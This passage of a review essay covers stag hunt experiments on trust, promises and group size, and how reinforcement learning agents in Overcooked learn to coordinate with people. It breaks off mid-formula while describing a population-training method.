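Cox, Karam and Murphy (2017), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, ran an experiment with 93 students in which one group had no partner to benefit. The first group played with each other. The second played against recorded choices from the first, knowing that nobody else would receive money from the result. In the stag hunt, 35 of 44 students (80%) hunted stag with a real partner, and 38 of 49 (78%) did so against recorded choices.

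Most of these students were evidently willing to hunt even when nobody else would benefit. But the game was a poor test of concern for a partner. It paid £5 for a joint hunt, nothing for hunting alone, £3 for taking the hare while the partner hunted and £1 if both took the hare, so hunting had the higher expected payoff whenever the partner's chance of hunting was above 1/3 (p*). Concern for the partner could change the choice only of students who thought that chance was below 1/3. The paper estimates that confirming a difference as small as the one observed would take more than 5,000 people per group.

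Capraro and colleagues looked for motives by comparing people's choices in two games. The first was a stag hunt with a threshold of 4/7. In the second, each of the 436 participants chose how to pay a group of three that included themselves, either 13 cents each or 13 cents for themselves and 23 and 13 for the other two. Their own pay was the same either way, so picking the unequal split suggests a wish for a larger total. Some participants read instructions that called this split "generous", while others read "unfair".

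Capraro and colleagues conclude that a preference for larger totals drives stag hunting more than a wish to do the right thing. Their participants also chose between an equal split and an unequal split with a larger total. Among people who saw the unequal split described as unfair, 73% of those who chose it had hunted the stag, against 59% of those who chose the equal split. Among people who saw it described as generous, the figures were 61% and 63%. The support for the conclusion is thin, because the link appears under only one of the two descriptions. The study also did not measure beliefs. People who like larger totals may expect others to like them too, and would then hunt the stag because they expect their partners to do the same.

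### Promises to hunt

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts, asking a player beforehand what it intends to do is worthless. Farrell and Rabin retell the argument in *Cheap Talk* (1996) with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8.

Artemis does better if Calliope hunts the stag, whatever Artemis plans to do herself. Her payoff rises from 0 to 9 if she hunts the stag, and from 7 to 8 if she hunts rabbits. She therefore has a reason to promise to hunt the stag either way, so Calliope learns nothing from the promise. With these payoffs, Calliope needs to be at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will hunt the stag before she does so herself, so the promise is unlikely to persuade her.

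The argument holds only if c is greater than m. When the two are equal, as in the example with agents A, B and C, a player who plans to take the hare gains nothing by misleading the partner. Even a slight preference for telling the truth would then make the promise informative.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Artemis's promise is self-committing, because once it is believed, keeping it yields 9 and breaking it yields 8, but it is not self-signalling. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is neither. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's point but still suspect that talking would do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate on the stag.

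Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988, in a passage quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), that the answer depends on when the speaker decides. If Artemis has settled on rabbits before she speaks, her words cannot change her own action, and she has reason to mislead Calliope. If she hasn't decided yet, she can expect Calliope to act on a promise to hunt the stag, which makes hunting it her best choice too.

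*Believing when Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2015) builds a formal model of this reply, in which the listener believes the speaker whenever the speaker could have reason to be truthful. If Artemis speaks before she chooses, she can truthfully announce either plan. Both players then hunt whatever she announces, and she prefers the 9 from the stag to the 7 from rabbits. If she speaks after choosing, she would say "stag" whichever she chose, so Calliope ignores her. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the listener is willing to believe. A listener who ignores every message is also consistent, because a speaker who expects to be ignored has no reason to make her messages accurate.

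Another reply assumes that players dislike lying. An earlier model showed that evolution selects only the best outcome if players tell the truth whenever lying would gain them nothing. Heller, in *Language, meaning, and games*, traces this result to a jump in the players' preferences, because they stop giving honesty any weight as soon as a lie brings any gain. A slight dislike of lying does not produce the result by itself.

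Leading theorists in the field have disagreed about this. Charness notes that Aumann's argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who had helped develop risk dominance, to stop using payoff dominance to choose between equilibria. In Charness's experiments, people mostly kept the promises they made before choosing, and their partners mostly believed them.

Keeping a promise to hunt stag is weak evidence of honesty. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, breaking her word would lower her payoff from 9 to 8, so she would keep it even if she were selfish. Keeping a promise would be stronger evidence of honesty in Farrell and Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, where a player who breaks a promise to a cooperating partner gets 8 instead of 7.

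### Trust without kindness

Skyrms treats the stag hunt as a problem of trust. Rational players can reach the better outcome, but "they need a measure of trust to do so". *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) also recommends the game for thinking about social trust, and points out that too much caution is a disadvantage in a cooperative group. In its version of the game, a joint hunt is worth 3 points and a hare is worth 2, so someone who takes the hare while everyone else hunts stag loses a point each time.

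Trust in this sense is an expectation about what the partner will do, and it does not require either player to wish the other well. Skyrms takes an example from David Hume, in which two neighbours agree to drain a meadow they share. Each knows that the project will fail if he does not do his part. They can rely on each other because each knows that the other wants the meadow drained.

Hume thought that a thousand neighbours could never manage to drain a meadow together. If the project needs everyone, small doubts about each person add up. If each of the other 999 neighbours is 99% likely to turn up, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000. A public-spirited neighbour might well stay at home, so refusing to cooperate is no better evidence of selfishness than cooperating is of kindness.

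Hume also describes learning to do someone a service "without bearing him any real kindness", expecting one in return. Skyrms illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. After each round, there is a 60% chance of another.

A player can either defect in every round or cooperate until the partner defects and defect from then on. If both players follow the second strategy, each earns 3/(1 − 0.6), or 7.5, on average over the whole game. If one player follows it and the other always defects, the first earns 4 and the other earns 7. If both always defect, each earns 5.

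These totals form a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3. Defecting gives a higher reward in any single round, but a selfish player who is more than two thirds sure that the partner will cooperate should cooperate too. A selfish player can therefore accept a lower reward in one round to gain more in later rounds.

Stag hunting can also spread through a group without anyone becoming more trusting. In a model that Skyrms developed with Robin Pemantle, some agents always hunt stag and others always hunt hare. They meet at random at first, but the more an agent earns from meeting a partner, the more likely it is to seek that partner out again. Stag hunters earn nothing from meeting hare hunters, so they end up meeting mostly one another, and the hare hunters are left together.

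If agents occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and choose partners faster than they change strategy, the hare hunters gradually become stag hunters. If they instead choose the best reply to their last partner, the group stays split between stag hunters and hare hunters. Based on such models, Skyrms (2008), in *Trust, risk, and the social contract*, sees no need to assume an inborn disposition to trust. Everyone in a group may hunt stag because of which agents met each other.

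### What a shared reward rules out

In Overcooked, the question of motive hardly arises, because both players receive the same reward. If R stands for this reward, the formula that Peysakhovich and Lerer use for a prosocial agent becomes

(1 − α)R + αR = R.

When the designer gives both players the same reward, helping the partner and helping oneself are the same thing, so the prosocial weight has no effect. A selfish agent, one that counts both players equally and one that ignores its own payoff would all train on the same reward, and no one could tell them apart from their play.

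In Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, an agent that passes an onion across the counter shows that it has learned how to raise a shared score, which takes some skill if it must also send dishes at the right time. The pass doesn't show generosity, because the agent cannot reach the pots and has no other use for the onion.

Players who share a reward can still doubt each other. In Counter Circuit, a player who doubts that the partner will pick up onions from the central counter may reasonably carry them around the loop instead. This resembles the stag hunter's doubt, but the Overcooked player has no temptation to act selfishly, because wasted time reduces both players' reward equally.

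A defender of the benchmark can reply that coordination is part of cooperation and worth testing for its own sake. In the ten-lever game, players who have no conflict can still fail to match if they cannot talk. Schlag and Vida find that even credible talk about plans can fail to bring about the best result when two players share the same interests and the speaker has three or more possible actions.

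Two cooks who wish each other well will still deliver few soups if they keep blocking the same doorway, so the coordination that Overcooked tests is useful to people who need help in a kitchen. The shared reward also makes failure easier to interpret. A pair that does badly in a stag hunt may be selfish, unwilling to risk relying on each other, or unable to catch the stag. In Overcooked, selfishness cannot be the cause because both cooks receive the same reward, so a low score points to poor skill or wrong expectations about the partner. A high score does not show what the agent would do if it could gain at its partner's expense.

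### Testing for a willingness to bear a cost

People seem to give cooperation more moral credit when it requires a sacrifice. Capraro and colleagues asked 87 people what the morally right choice was in their stag hunt, and 61% said cooperation. In an earlier study, 81% of 160 people said the same of the prisoner's dilemma. Capraro and colleagues suggest that much of the difference arises because cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma means giving up some of one's own payoff.

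A test of willingness to bear a cost needs separate payoffs and an act that helps the partner at the agent's own expense, whatever the partner does. Suppose the act costs the agent k points and gives the partner b points. An agent with prosocial weight α should help if

αb > (1 − α)k.

The agent's belief about its partner does not appear in this condition, so the test avoids the problem of telling agents A and B apart. An experimenter can vary k and b to find the point at which the agent stops helping, then estimate α from that point.

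An experimenter could adapt Overcooked for this purpose by giving each cook points only for its own deliveries. One cook could then give up 5 points to hand over a dish that lets the other earn 20. An agent should help if its prosocial weight is above 0.2. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent can hand over a dish when it loses no points by doing so, since an agent that never learned the movement would otherwise look selfish.

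The partner must have no chance to repay the help later, or the test becomes the repeated game that Skyrms describes. The test also needs a version in which cooperating benefits nobody. Cox and colleagues included a prisoner's dilemma in their experiment, in which cooperating cost a student £2 if the other player cooperated and £1 if not. Twelve of 44 students (27%) cooperated with a real partner, and 11 of 49 (22%) cooperated when nobody else stood to gain.

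The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect of concern for the partner, but some people clearly accept a lower payoff for reasons other than the partner's benefit. They may have misread the payoffs or followed a habit. A learning agent could also accept a lower payoff for another reason if it carried over a policy from a game in which helping increased its own reward.

As with hunting the stag, what the result shows also depends on the training reward. If that reward included the partner's payoff, an agent that gives up some of its own payoff to help shows that the training worked. If the reward covered only the agent's own payoff, training on this same choice would teach it not to help, and any remaining help might only mean that it had not finished learning. The test is more informative when the experimenter does not know the training reward, or when the agent faces a kind of sacrifice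 it never met in training.

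## How do people cooperate in a stag hunt, and what would count as human-like?

People often fail to hunt the stag together, even when they all know that doing so gives each of them the highest payoff. In many versions of the game, an agent that always hunts the stag would behave quite unlike a person. How often people hunt the stag depends on the payoffs, the number of players, and whether they can talk beforehand.

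### Group size

In 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published an experiment with a minimum-effort game, which works like the weak-link game that Peysakhovich and Lerer later gave their agents. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the minimum-effort game as a stag hunt in which each hunter chooses how much effort to make.

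Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. In groups of 14 to 16, students' first choices varied widely, but later choices soon fell, and within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing 1, the lowest effort.

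The players understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% chose it immediately and 96% did by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds.

Pairs of students did much better with the same payoffs, as long as they stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

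Probability explains part of the difference between pairs and large groups. Suppose a player expects everyone else to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains the player 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone does not, so it is worthwhile if the chance that they all choose 7 is at least 50%. In a pair, the other player must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7. With 14 others who choose independently, each must be about 95% likely to do so.

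This does not explain why fixed pairs did better than changing ones, since a player needs the same confidence in both. But in a fixed pair, a player can accept a loss in one round to encourage the partner to choose a higher effort in the next. Crawford thinks students tried to influence later choices this way only in fixed pairs, and otherwise used earlier rounds mainly to predict what others would do.

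Di Girolamo (2015) also found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six. So results from two people who play together for many rounds are a poor standard for judging a large team of agents, or two agents that meet once.

### Payoffs

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. People hunted less often in games with a higher threshold belief (p*), and this pattern became stronger with practice. But in games with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, the share who hunted in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%.

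Most of the earlier games had thresholds between 2/3 and 4/5, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. In its main version, 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Each player always earned 90 points (h) for a joint hunt and 60 (m) when both took the hare. The payoffs for taking the hare while the partner hunted (c) and for hunting alone (g) varied. The table shows six of the games.

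| c | g | p* | Hunted in round 1 | Hunted in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

In the first three rows c is below m, which violates the earlier definition, but the formula for p* still works. By the final round, nearly everyone hunted stag in the first game and hardly anyone did in the last game. There, two agents that always hunted stag would earn more than most pairs of students, but an agent that imitated the students would take the hare about nine times in ten.

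The threshold does not fully explain how often students hunted. They hunted more often in the fifth game than in the third, although the fifth requires much more confidence in the partner. A lone hunter gets 40 points in the fifth game and 20 in the third, so some students may have paid more attention to the worst outcome than to the odds that their partner would hunt.

The share of people who hunt also varies within the same game. In a game with c = 25 and g = 10, where p* is 0.43, the share who hunted rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Other students, who played only one game per round, hunted more often in the game from the fourth row as they gained experience, and most ended up hunting even though the hare was risk-dominant. To test whether an agent plays like a person, an experimenter must therefore present the game to both in the same way and compare the spread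 of results as well as the average.

Doubt about the partner seems to explain people's caution in these games better than a dislike of gambling does. In another version, points determined a student's chance of winning $35 instead of converting directly into money. This removes the usual reason for a risk-averse person to prefer the hare, but students played in much the same way. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) also found that people who hunt the stag are more likely to cooperate in repeated games with no fixed end. They suggest that such people are less put off by doubt about their partner.

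In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) kept p* at 4/5 and varied how much a player loses by making the worse choice. Each of the 192 participants played one of three games for 75 rounds. In all three, a joint hunt paid 45 and hunting alone paid 0. The two hare payoffs, c and m, were 35 and 40 in the first game, 40 and 20 in the second, and 42 and 12 in the third.

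If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting beats the hare by

[(h − c) + (m − g)] × (q − p*).

The term in square brackets is 50, 25 or 15 in the three games. If the partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare, choosing hare earns 15, 7.5 or 4.5 more points on average. Battalio and colleagues call this difference the optimization premium, and found that people chose stag less often when it was larger. The same expression gives the speed at which the policy gradient learners described earlier change their choices. A larger premium makes them abandon stag faster, but does not change the belief at which they start to abandon it.

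The three games also differ in how safe the hare is. Its payoff varies by 5 points in the first game, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, while the payoff from hunting the stag always varies by 45. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* varies the premium and the relative risk separately. Making the hare safer relative to the stag sharply increased hare choices at the same premium, but raising the premium had no effect at the same relative risk. The hare's safety may therefore account for much of the original result.

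### Messages before the game

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a stag hunt in which p* was 4/5. Without communication, people overwhelmingly chose the hare. They reached the stag when both players could send a message before choosing, but did so less reliably when only one could.

This may be because a single speaker cannot tell whether the listener believes the message. If both players announce that they will hunt, each has some evidence of the other's plan and knows that the other has evidence too.

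In this game, hunting hare gave a player the same payoff whatever the partner did, so Aumann's argument against promises to hunt stag does not apply. Two-way messages succeeded here, but they might not work as well in a game where the argument does apply. Their success still shows that agents that cannot communicate should be compared with people who cannot communicate either.

### Children, chimpanzees and monkeys

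Most people who play the stag hunt in a laboratory read instructions and see a table of payoffs, which animals cannot do. Brosnan and colleagues (2011), in *Responses to the Assurance game in monkeys, apes, and humans using equivalent procedures*, tried to remove this advantage by giving capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and people the same game under closely matched conditions. The species differed, but less than one might expect, and people who played under rules suited to animals did not behave as people typically do. Some of the apparent human advantage in other studies may therefore come from the instructions. Comparisons between people and learning agents have the same problem, because the agents usually have to discover the payoffs by playing.

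Duguid and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, varied the risk and how easily partners could see each other. When the hare was worth little and partners could easily see each other, pairs of chimpanzees and pairs of children both coordinated on the stag more than 90% of the time. When the hare was worth more and the partner was harder to see, chimpanzees became less successful, while children remained highly successful by communicating more often and more specifically.

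Children and chimpanzees did equally well in the easy version. A difference appeared only when the players had less information and more to lose. A test that uses only easy games could miss a similar difference between people and trained agents.

### Acting together

Two hunters may both choose the stag while doing little that we would ordinarily call working together. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that shared cooperative activity requires each participant to respond to the other's intentions and actions, be committed to the joint activity, and be prepared to help the other play their part. He does not count a duet as shared cooperative activity if the singers follow each other's cues in perfect time but are unwilling to help each other if one loses the tune.

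The philosopher Margaret Gilbert puts more weight on obligation. In her view, if two people are walking together and one leaves without a word, the other has a right to object, because neither can cancel a joint commitment alone. Bratman explains shared activity through individuals' intentions and thinks people can act together without owing each other anything. Both accounts give us reason to look for help and mutual adjustment, but Gilbert's also gives us reason to look at what happens when someone withdraws.

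The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that human partners think of themselves as a "we" with a common goal and separate roles, and that other animals do not. He calls this shared intentionality. *Imagined We* (Zhao, 2023) reviews the evidence from children. At 18 months, toddlers try to bring back a partner who stops taking part in a joint activity. Young children who receive their own reward early tend to keep working until their partner is rewarded too. They do this more often than they help someone who asks for help outside a joint task, so a general wish to be helpful does not fully explain it.

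Older children also acknowledge that they are leaving when they break a commitment, and they protest when a partner fails to do their part. Three-year-olds who receive more than their share often even out the rewards after working with a partner, but not when they haven't worked together. The evidence from toddlers is harder to interpret, because a toddler who tries to bring a partner back may just want an enjoyable game to continue.

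Adults also repair cooperation. In *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (2021), participants in one version could choose whom to play with. Stag hunters excluded those who played safe, who then changed their behavior and were let back in. Groups did better than when everyone had to play with everyone else, although participants rarely excluded anyone. Excluding a partner who plays safe is also in a hunter's own interest, so this kind of repair does not require a sense of obligation.

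Working with someone may also require estimating how far ahead they think. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) describes a model of players who reason about each other to a limited depth. A player at the lowest level ignores the partner's reasoning, a player at the next level plans around such a partner, and so on. Reasoning too deeply can be a mistake, because a hunter who assumes the partner will anticipate a complicated plan may end up alone with the stag.

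Yoshida and colleagues compared models with and without this kind of inference on choices from a stag hunt, and showed that an experimenter can estimate a player's depth of reasoning from those choices. They also point out that an agent without such reasoning can behave the same way if its reward includes enough concern for others. A similar problem arose with agents A and B, where confidence and concern led to the same choice. An experimenter could distinguish reasoning from concern by changing how the partner reasons while keeping everyone's payoffs the same.

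### The objection to a shared reward

Zhao argues that multi-agent reinforcement learning usually defines cooperation as maximizing a joint reward. Agents trained this way have no reason to leave the team, so they only have to learn how to work together well. People usually bring private interests to a joint task, even if only a wish to save effort, and have to keep cooperating despite them.

This objection applies directly to Overcooked because its players share a score. It doesn't apply to a stag hunt with separate payoffs, unless a designer trains agents on their partner's payoff, in which case it partly applies.

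Zhao reintroduced private interests in a simulated hunt where several predators chased a faster prey and each was penalized for its own movement. The experiment varied how they divided the reward, from equal shares to a split that favored whoever was closest to the kill. Predators with equal shares did worse as the movement penalty increased, and when it was high enough, they stopped hunting and earned nothing. Those whose reward depended on being close to the kill kept catching prey.

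This is a free-rider problem. In a group of six with equal shares, a predator receives only one sixth of any extra reward its effort brings but bears the full penalty for that effort. The experiment shows that agents trained to share a reward may stop working together when each agent bears the penalty for its own effort. It does not show that agents fail when they share everything, because the penalties were not shared.

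In another version, movement was free, but there were one, two or four prey, and the three predators needed to chase the same one. The trained agents caught less as the number of prey rose, because each tended to turn towards the nearest one, while people still coordinated well.

Zhao's alternative, Imagined We, gives each agent an estimate of which prey "we" are hunting. The agent picks a likely target, works out what each member of the group should do to catch it, and does its own part. It then watches the others, raises the probability of targets that fit their movements, and picks again. This lets agents settle on a common target without sending messages. Their performance did not fall significantly as the number of prey increased.

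The result is encouraging but leaves some doubt about how closely the Imagined We agents resemble people. They kept hold of the prey for longer than the ordinary agents did, but not for as long as people. Zhao also measured how widely each group spread its contacts among the prey, with a lower score meaning a more consistent target. People and the Imagined We agents both scored higher than the ordinary agents, so they were similar on this measure, but their scores do not support the claim that they stayed more focused. The Imagined We agents still use ordinary multi-agent learning to plan their movements, so their success comes from adding an estimate of the group's goal to reward learning.

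### How much simple learning can explain

A sceptic can reply that much human coordination needs no idea of "we". Suppose two people each have two buttons, one that rewards the other person and one that penalises them, but neither person knows that they are connected. Each repeats an action after a reward and switches after a penalty.

If both people press the reward button, both keep pressing it. If both press the penalty button, both switch and start rewarding each other. If only one presses the reward button, that person is penalized and switches, while the other is rewarded and stays. Both are then pressing the penalty button, so both switch to the reward button. Whatever they press first, they are rewarding each other within two rounds of that start, although neither knows that the other exists. Real people follow this rule of staying after a reward and switching after a penalty less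 strictly, and they learn more slowly, but pairs can learn to cooperate in such experiments without intending to.

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* makes a similar case for the stag hunt. Besides its simulations, it reports an experiment in which 45 pairs of people moved along a line towards one of two rewards without knowing the payoffs. Over 5,186 rounds, both players went for the stag 56% of the time and for the hare 27%, and they split in the other 17%. The 56% is close to the result for the fastest simulated learners, which both went for the stag about half the time under the same relative payoffs.

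The match is only rough. The simulated agents chose without seeing each other, whereas people could watch which way their partner was moving and change direction. The game was also easy, with a threshold of 1/4. Many different learning rules could produce a figure near one half, so the resemblance is weak evidence of how people reached their decisions.

Simple learning is most convincing when it explains average rates of hunting over many rounds. It is less convincing when a child keeps working after receiving a reward, since the child has nothing more to gain from the task. The child may have learned to do this from past praise for finishing things together. Testing that explanation would require knowing what the child had learned before, which is difficult with children but often possible with artificial agents.

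### What a test could look for

The table lists behavior that would make an agent's cooperation look more like people's. We can look for this behavior without deciding whether the agent has intentions or feels obliged.

| Mark | What the experimenter would observe |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to risk | The agent hunts less often when p* or the number of players rises, at rates close to those of people in the same conditions |
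| Adjustment to the partner | It changes its plan when the partner's skill or depth of reasoning changes but the payoffs do not |
| Communication | It signals more, and more specifically, when the risk is higher or the partner is harder to see |
| Commitment | It keeps to the joint target when a tempting alternative appears, or after it has received its own share |
| Support and repair | It helps a partner who is struggling, and tries to bring back one who has left |

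Each sign of human-like cooperation needs a comparison in which the partner is absent or does not need the agent. An agent that keeps working after receiving its own reward may be repeating a habit, which we could detect by checking whether it does the same when nobody else is waiting for a reward. The test situation should also differ from those in training, because a designer could have rewarded any of these behaviors directly.

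A single-decision stag hunt can show only the first mark, and only if the agent plays several versions of the game. For an agent to show commitment or repair, the game must last long enough for one player to leave and the other to respond.

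## Why do agents that cook well with their own copies do worse with people?

In self-play, an agent cooks only with a partner that moves as it does. People walk more slowly, take other routes and use other pots, and a self-play agent has not practiced responding to them. Carroll and colleagues measured the resulting drop in Overcooked scores in 2019. Later methods give the agent more varied training partners or let it adjust to its partner during play.

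### When a partner makes a mistake

Programs that learned Go and other competitive games by self-play also trained without people, yet they beat human experts. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games in which an agent moves and a person replies. In the zero-sum game, the person tries to keep the agent's reward low. The agent picks a move that yields 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, both try to get the highest shared reward. The agent picks the move that yields 8 with the best reply, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

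In a zero-sum game, the agent picks the move whose lowest possible reward, across the person's replies, is highest. An unexpected reply can therefore only raise its reward or leave it unchanged. In a common-payoff game, an agent that counts on a perfect partner picks the move with the highest possible reward, so an unexpected reply can only lower its reward or leave it unchanged.

An agent that knew how often people make mistakes could choose better. Suppose another move in the common-payoff game gave 5 points whatever the person did. If the person finds the right reply with probability q, the riskier move gives 8q + (1 − q) points on average, which is more than 5 only if q is above 4/7. A stag hunter makes the same calculation, but q depends on the partner's willingness to take a risk rather than, as in Overcooked, on the partner's skill.

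### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues estimated how people play by recording pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long.

The next step was behavior cloning, which treats the recordings as labelled examples. Each example pairs a description of the kitchen at one moment, such as the distance to the nearest onion, with the action the person took. A neural network takes the description as input and outputs a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty −log(probability of the action the person took), which is large when the network gave that action a low probability.

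Carroll and colleagues split the recordings at random and trained a separate network on each half. They used one network as a training partner for a new agent and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing, so that an agent could not do well just by learning its training partner's quirks. This is still an easier test than playing with a new person, because both networks imitate people from the same website who passed the same filter.

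The imitations of human players sometimes repeated an action that had no effect, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three timesteps in one place. In the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts, the imitations scored well below the average person.

The new agent, which we call the human-aware agent, learned by ordinary reinforcement learning with the human model as its partner. In four of the five layouts, it began in self-play and moved gradually to the human model, because agents that trained only with a competent model often let it do all the work and never learned to cook.

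### How the agents did with the human proxy

Agents trained by self-play scored very well with their own copies, but with the human proxy they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people and had not been trained to raise the score. Agents trained together in a population of three had the same problem. The human-aware agent did better than all of these.

The proxy is a weaker cook than the self-play agent, so part of the drop from self-play scores would occur even if the two coordinated well. To measure this part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy. Its score, a rough estimate of the best a learning agent can do with that partner, was lower than what two self-play agents achieve together. The self-play agent scored even lower with the proxy, and this further gap reflects how badly its habits fitted the proxy's.

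The experimenters found a similar pattern with planning programs, which search for the best sequence of moves instead of learning one. A program that planned for two perfect cooks did badly with the proxy, largely because its plans were based on faster movement. A program given an exact model of the proxy did much better. But a program that planned with the other human model, which differs slightly from the proxy, often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. A model of people may be of little use to a planner if it is even slightly wrong, while the learning agents coped with the same error.

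### How they did with people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk for the user study. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent, for about a minute per layout. The human-aware agent outperformed the other two types in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some cases, it also scored higher with a person than two people did together.

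The overall difference between the agents was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). Scores varied about six and a half times as much between types of agent as we would expect by chance. The human-aware agent scored higher than each of the others (p = .01 compared with self-play, and p < .01 compared with the small population).

These figures exclude 41 games in which the recording was incomplete, or the person did nothing or mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = .06). The exclusions were spread fairly evenly across the three agents (15, 11 and 15 games), so they probably did not favor any of them. Still, the study had only sixty participants and the significance of its result depends on these exclusions, so it is only moderate evidence that training with a human model works better than self-play.

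The advantage was also smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the proxy could not do. The difference may also have arisen because the human model predicted real people less well than it predicted the proxy, or because the researchers improved the agents' training settings after the user study but reran only the simulations.

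In the recordings, people had to work around the self-play agents' behavior. In Asymmetric Advantages, these agents used only the top pot. If the person started filling the bottom one, the agent waited for someone to collect soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually acted as if traffic would move in one direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until that person moved. In Cramped Room, they delivered soup by stepping right and then down, even when someone was standing in the top right corner and going down first would have avoided that person. People learned to keep out of the corner.

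The human-aware agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. But it could not benefit from people's ability to learn, because the model it trained with never changed its behavior.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording people is expensive and may not be necessary. Carroll and colleagues doubted that their human model helped merely by exposing agents to more situations, partly because training in a population should also do that and had not helped. But their population had only three agents, which may all have learned to play alike.

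Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a larger and more varied set of partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random numbers that set their initial networks.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the fully trained one, and the one whose score was closest to half the final score.
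3. Freeze all 96 versions, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent to raise the shared score, giving it a randomly chosen partner from the 96 in each game.

Agents from separate runs settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and the early versions stand in for unskilled players. Because these partners do not learn during its training, the new agent has to adapt to them. Its memory lets it respond to what its partner has been doing.

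The method depended heavily on its unskilled partners, which were early versions from the self-play runs. When Strouse and colleagues left them out, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Increasing the number of self-play runs from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, and 128 runs added almost nothing. Four runs with their early versions therefore did much better than 32 without them, so at least in these kitchens, practice with unskilled partners seems to matter more than practice with many conventions.

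In the human study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents and earned 10 cents per dish. Pairs with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than pairs with any other agent. The table gives each difference as a t value, which is the difference divided by its standard error, an estimate of how much the difference would vary by chance if the study were repeated. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

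| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Deliveries (t) | Participants' preference (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| 32 agents trained together | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Training with a human model | 7.8 | 2.0 |

People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent in every comparison, though the last result was only just significant (p = .047). They also clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to the one from the group of 32, although they delivered about as many soups with each. The score therefore doesn't measure everything people care about in a partner. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know to move around people, while others got "stuck" until the person moved out of their way.

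Pot use may help explain the difference in scores. In kitchens with two pots, people used both almost equally, and so did the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time. The other agents strongly preferred one pot, a fault Carroll and colleagues had already described in self-play agents.

The study shows that an agent can learn to work with people without any recordings of them. The evidence that recordings have little value is weaker, because Strouse and colleagues trained each human model on half of only five recorded games per layout, while each of their 32 self-play partners trained for a billion timesteps. They suggest combining the two approaches.

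### Finding more varied partners

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the variety among its partners to chance. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward it directly. In their method, MEP, each agent in the population receives the score plus a bonus of

−α log π̄(a),

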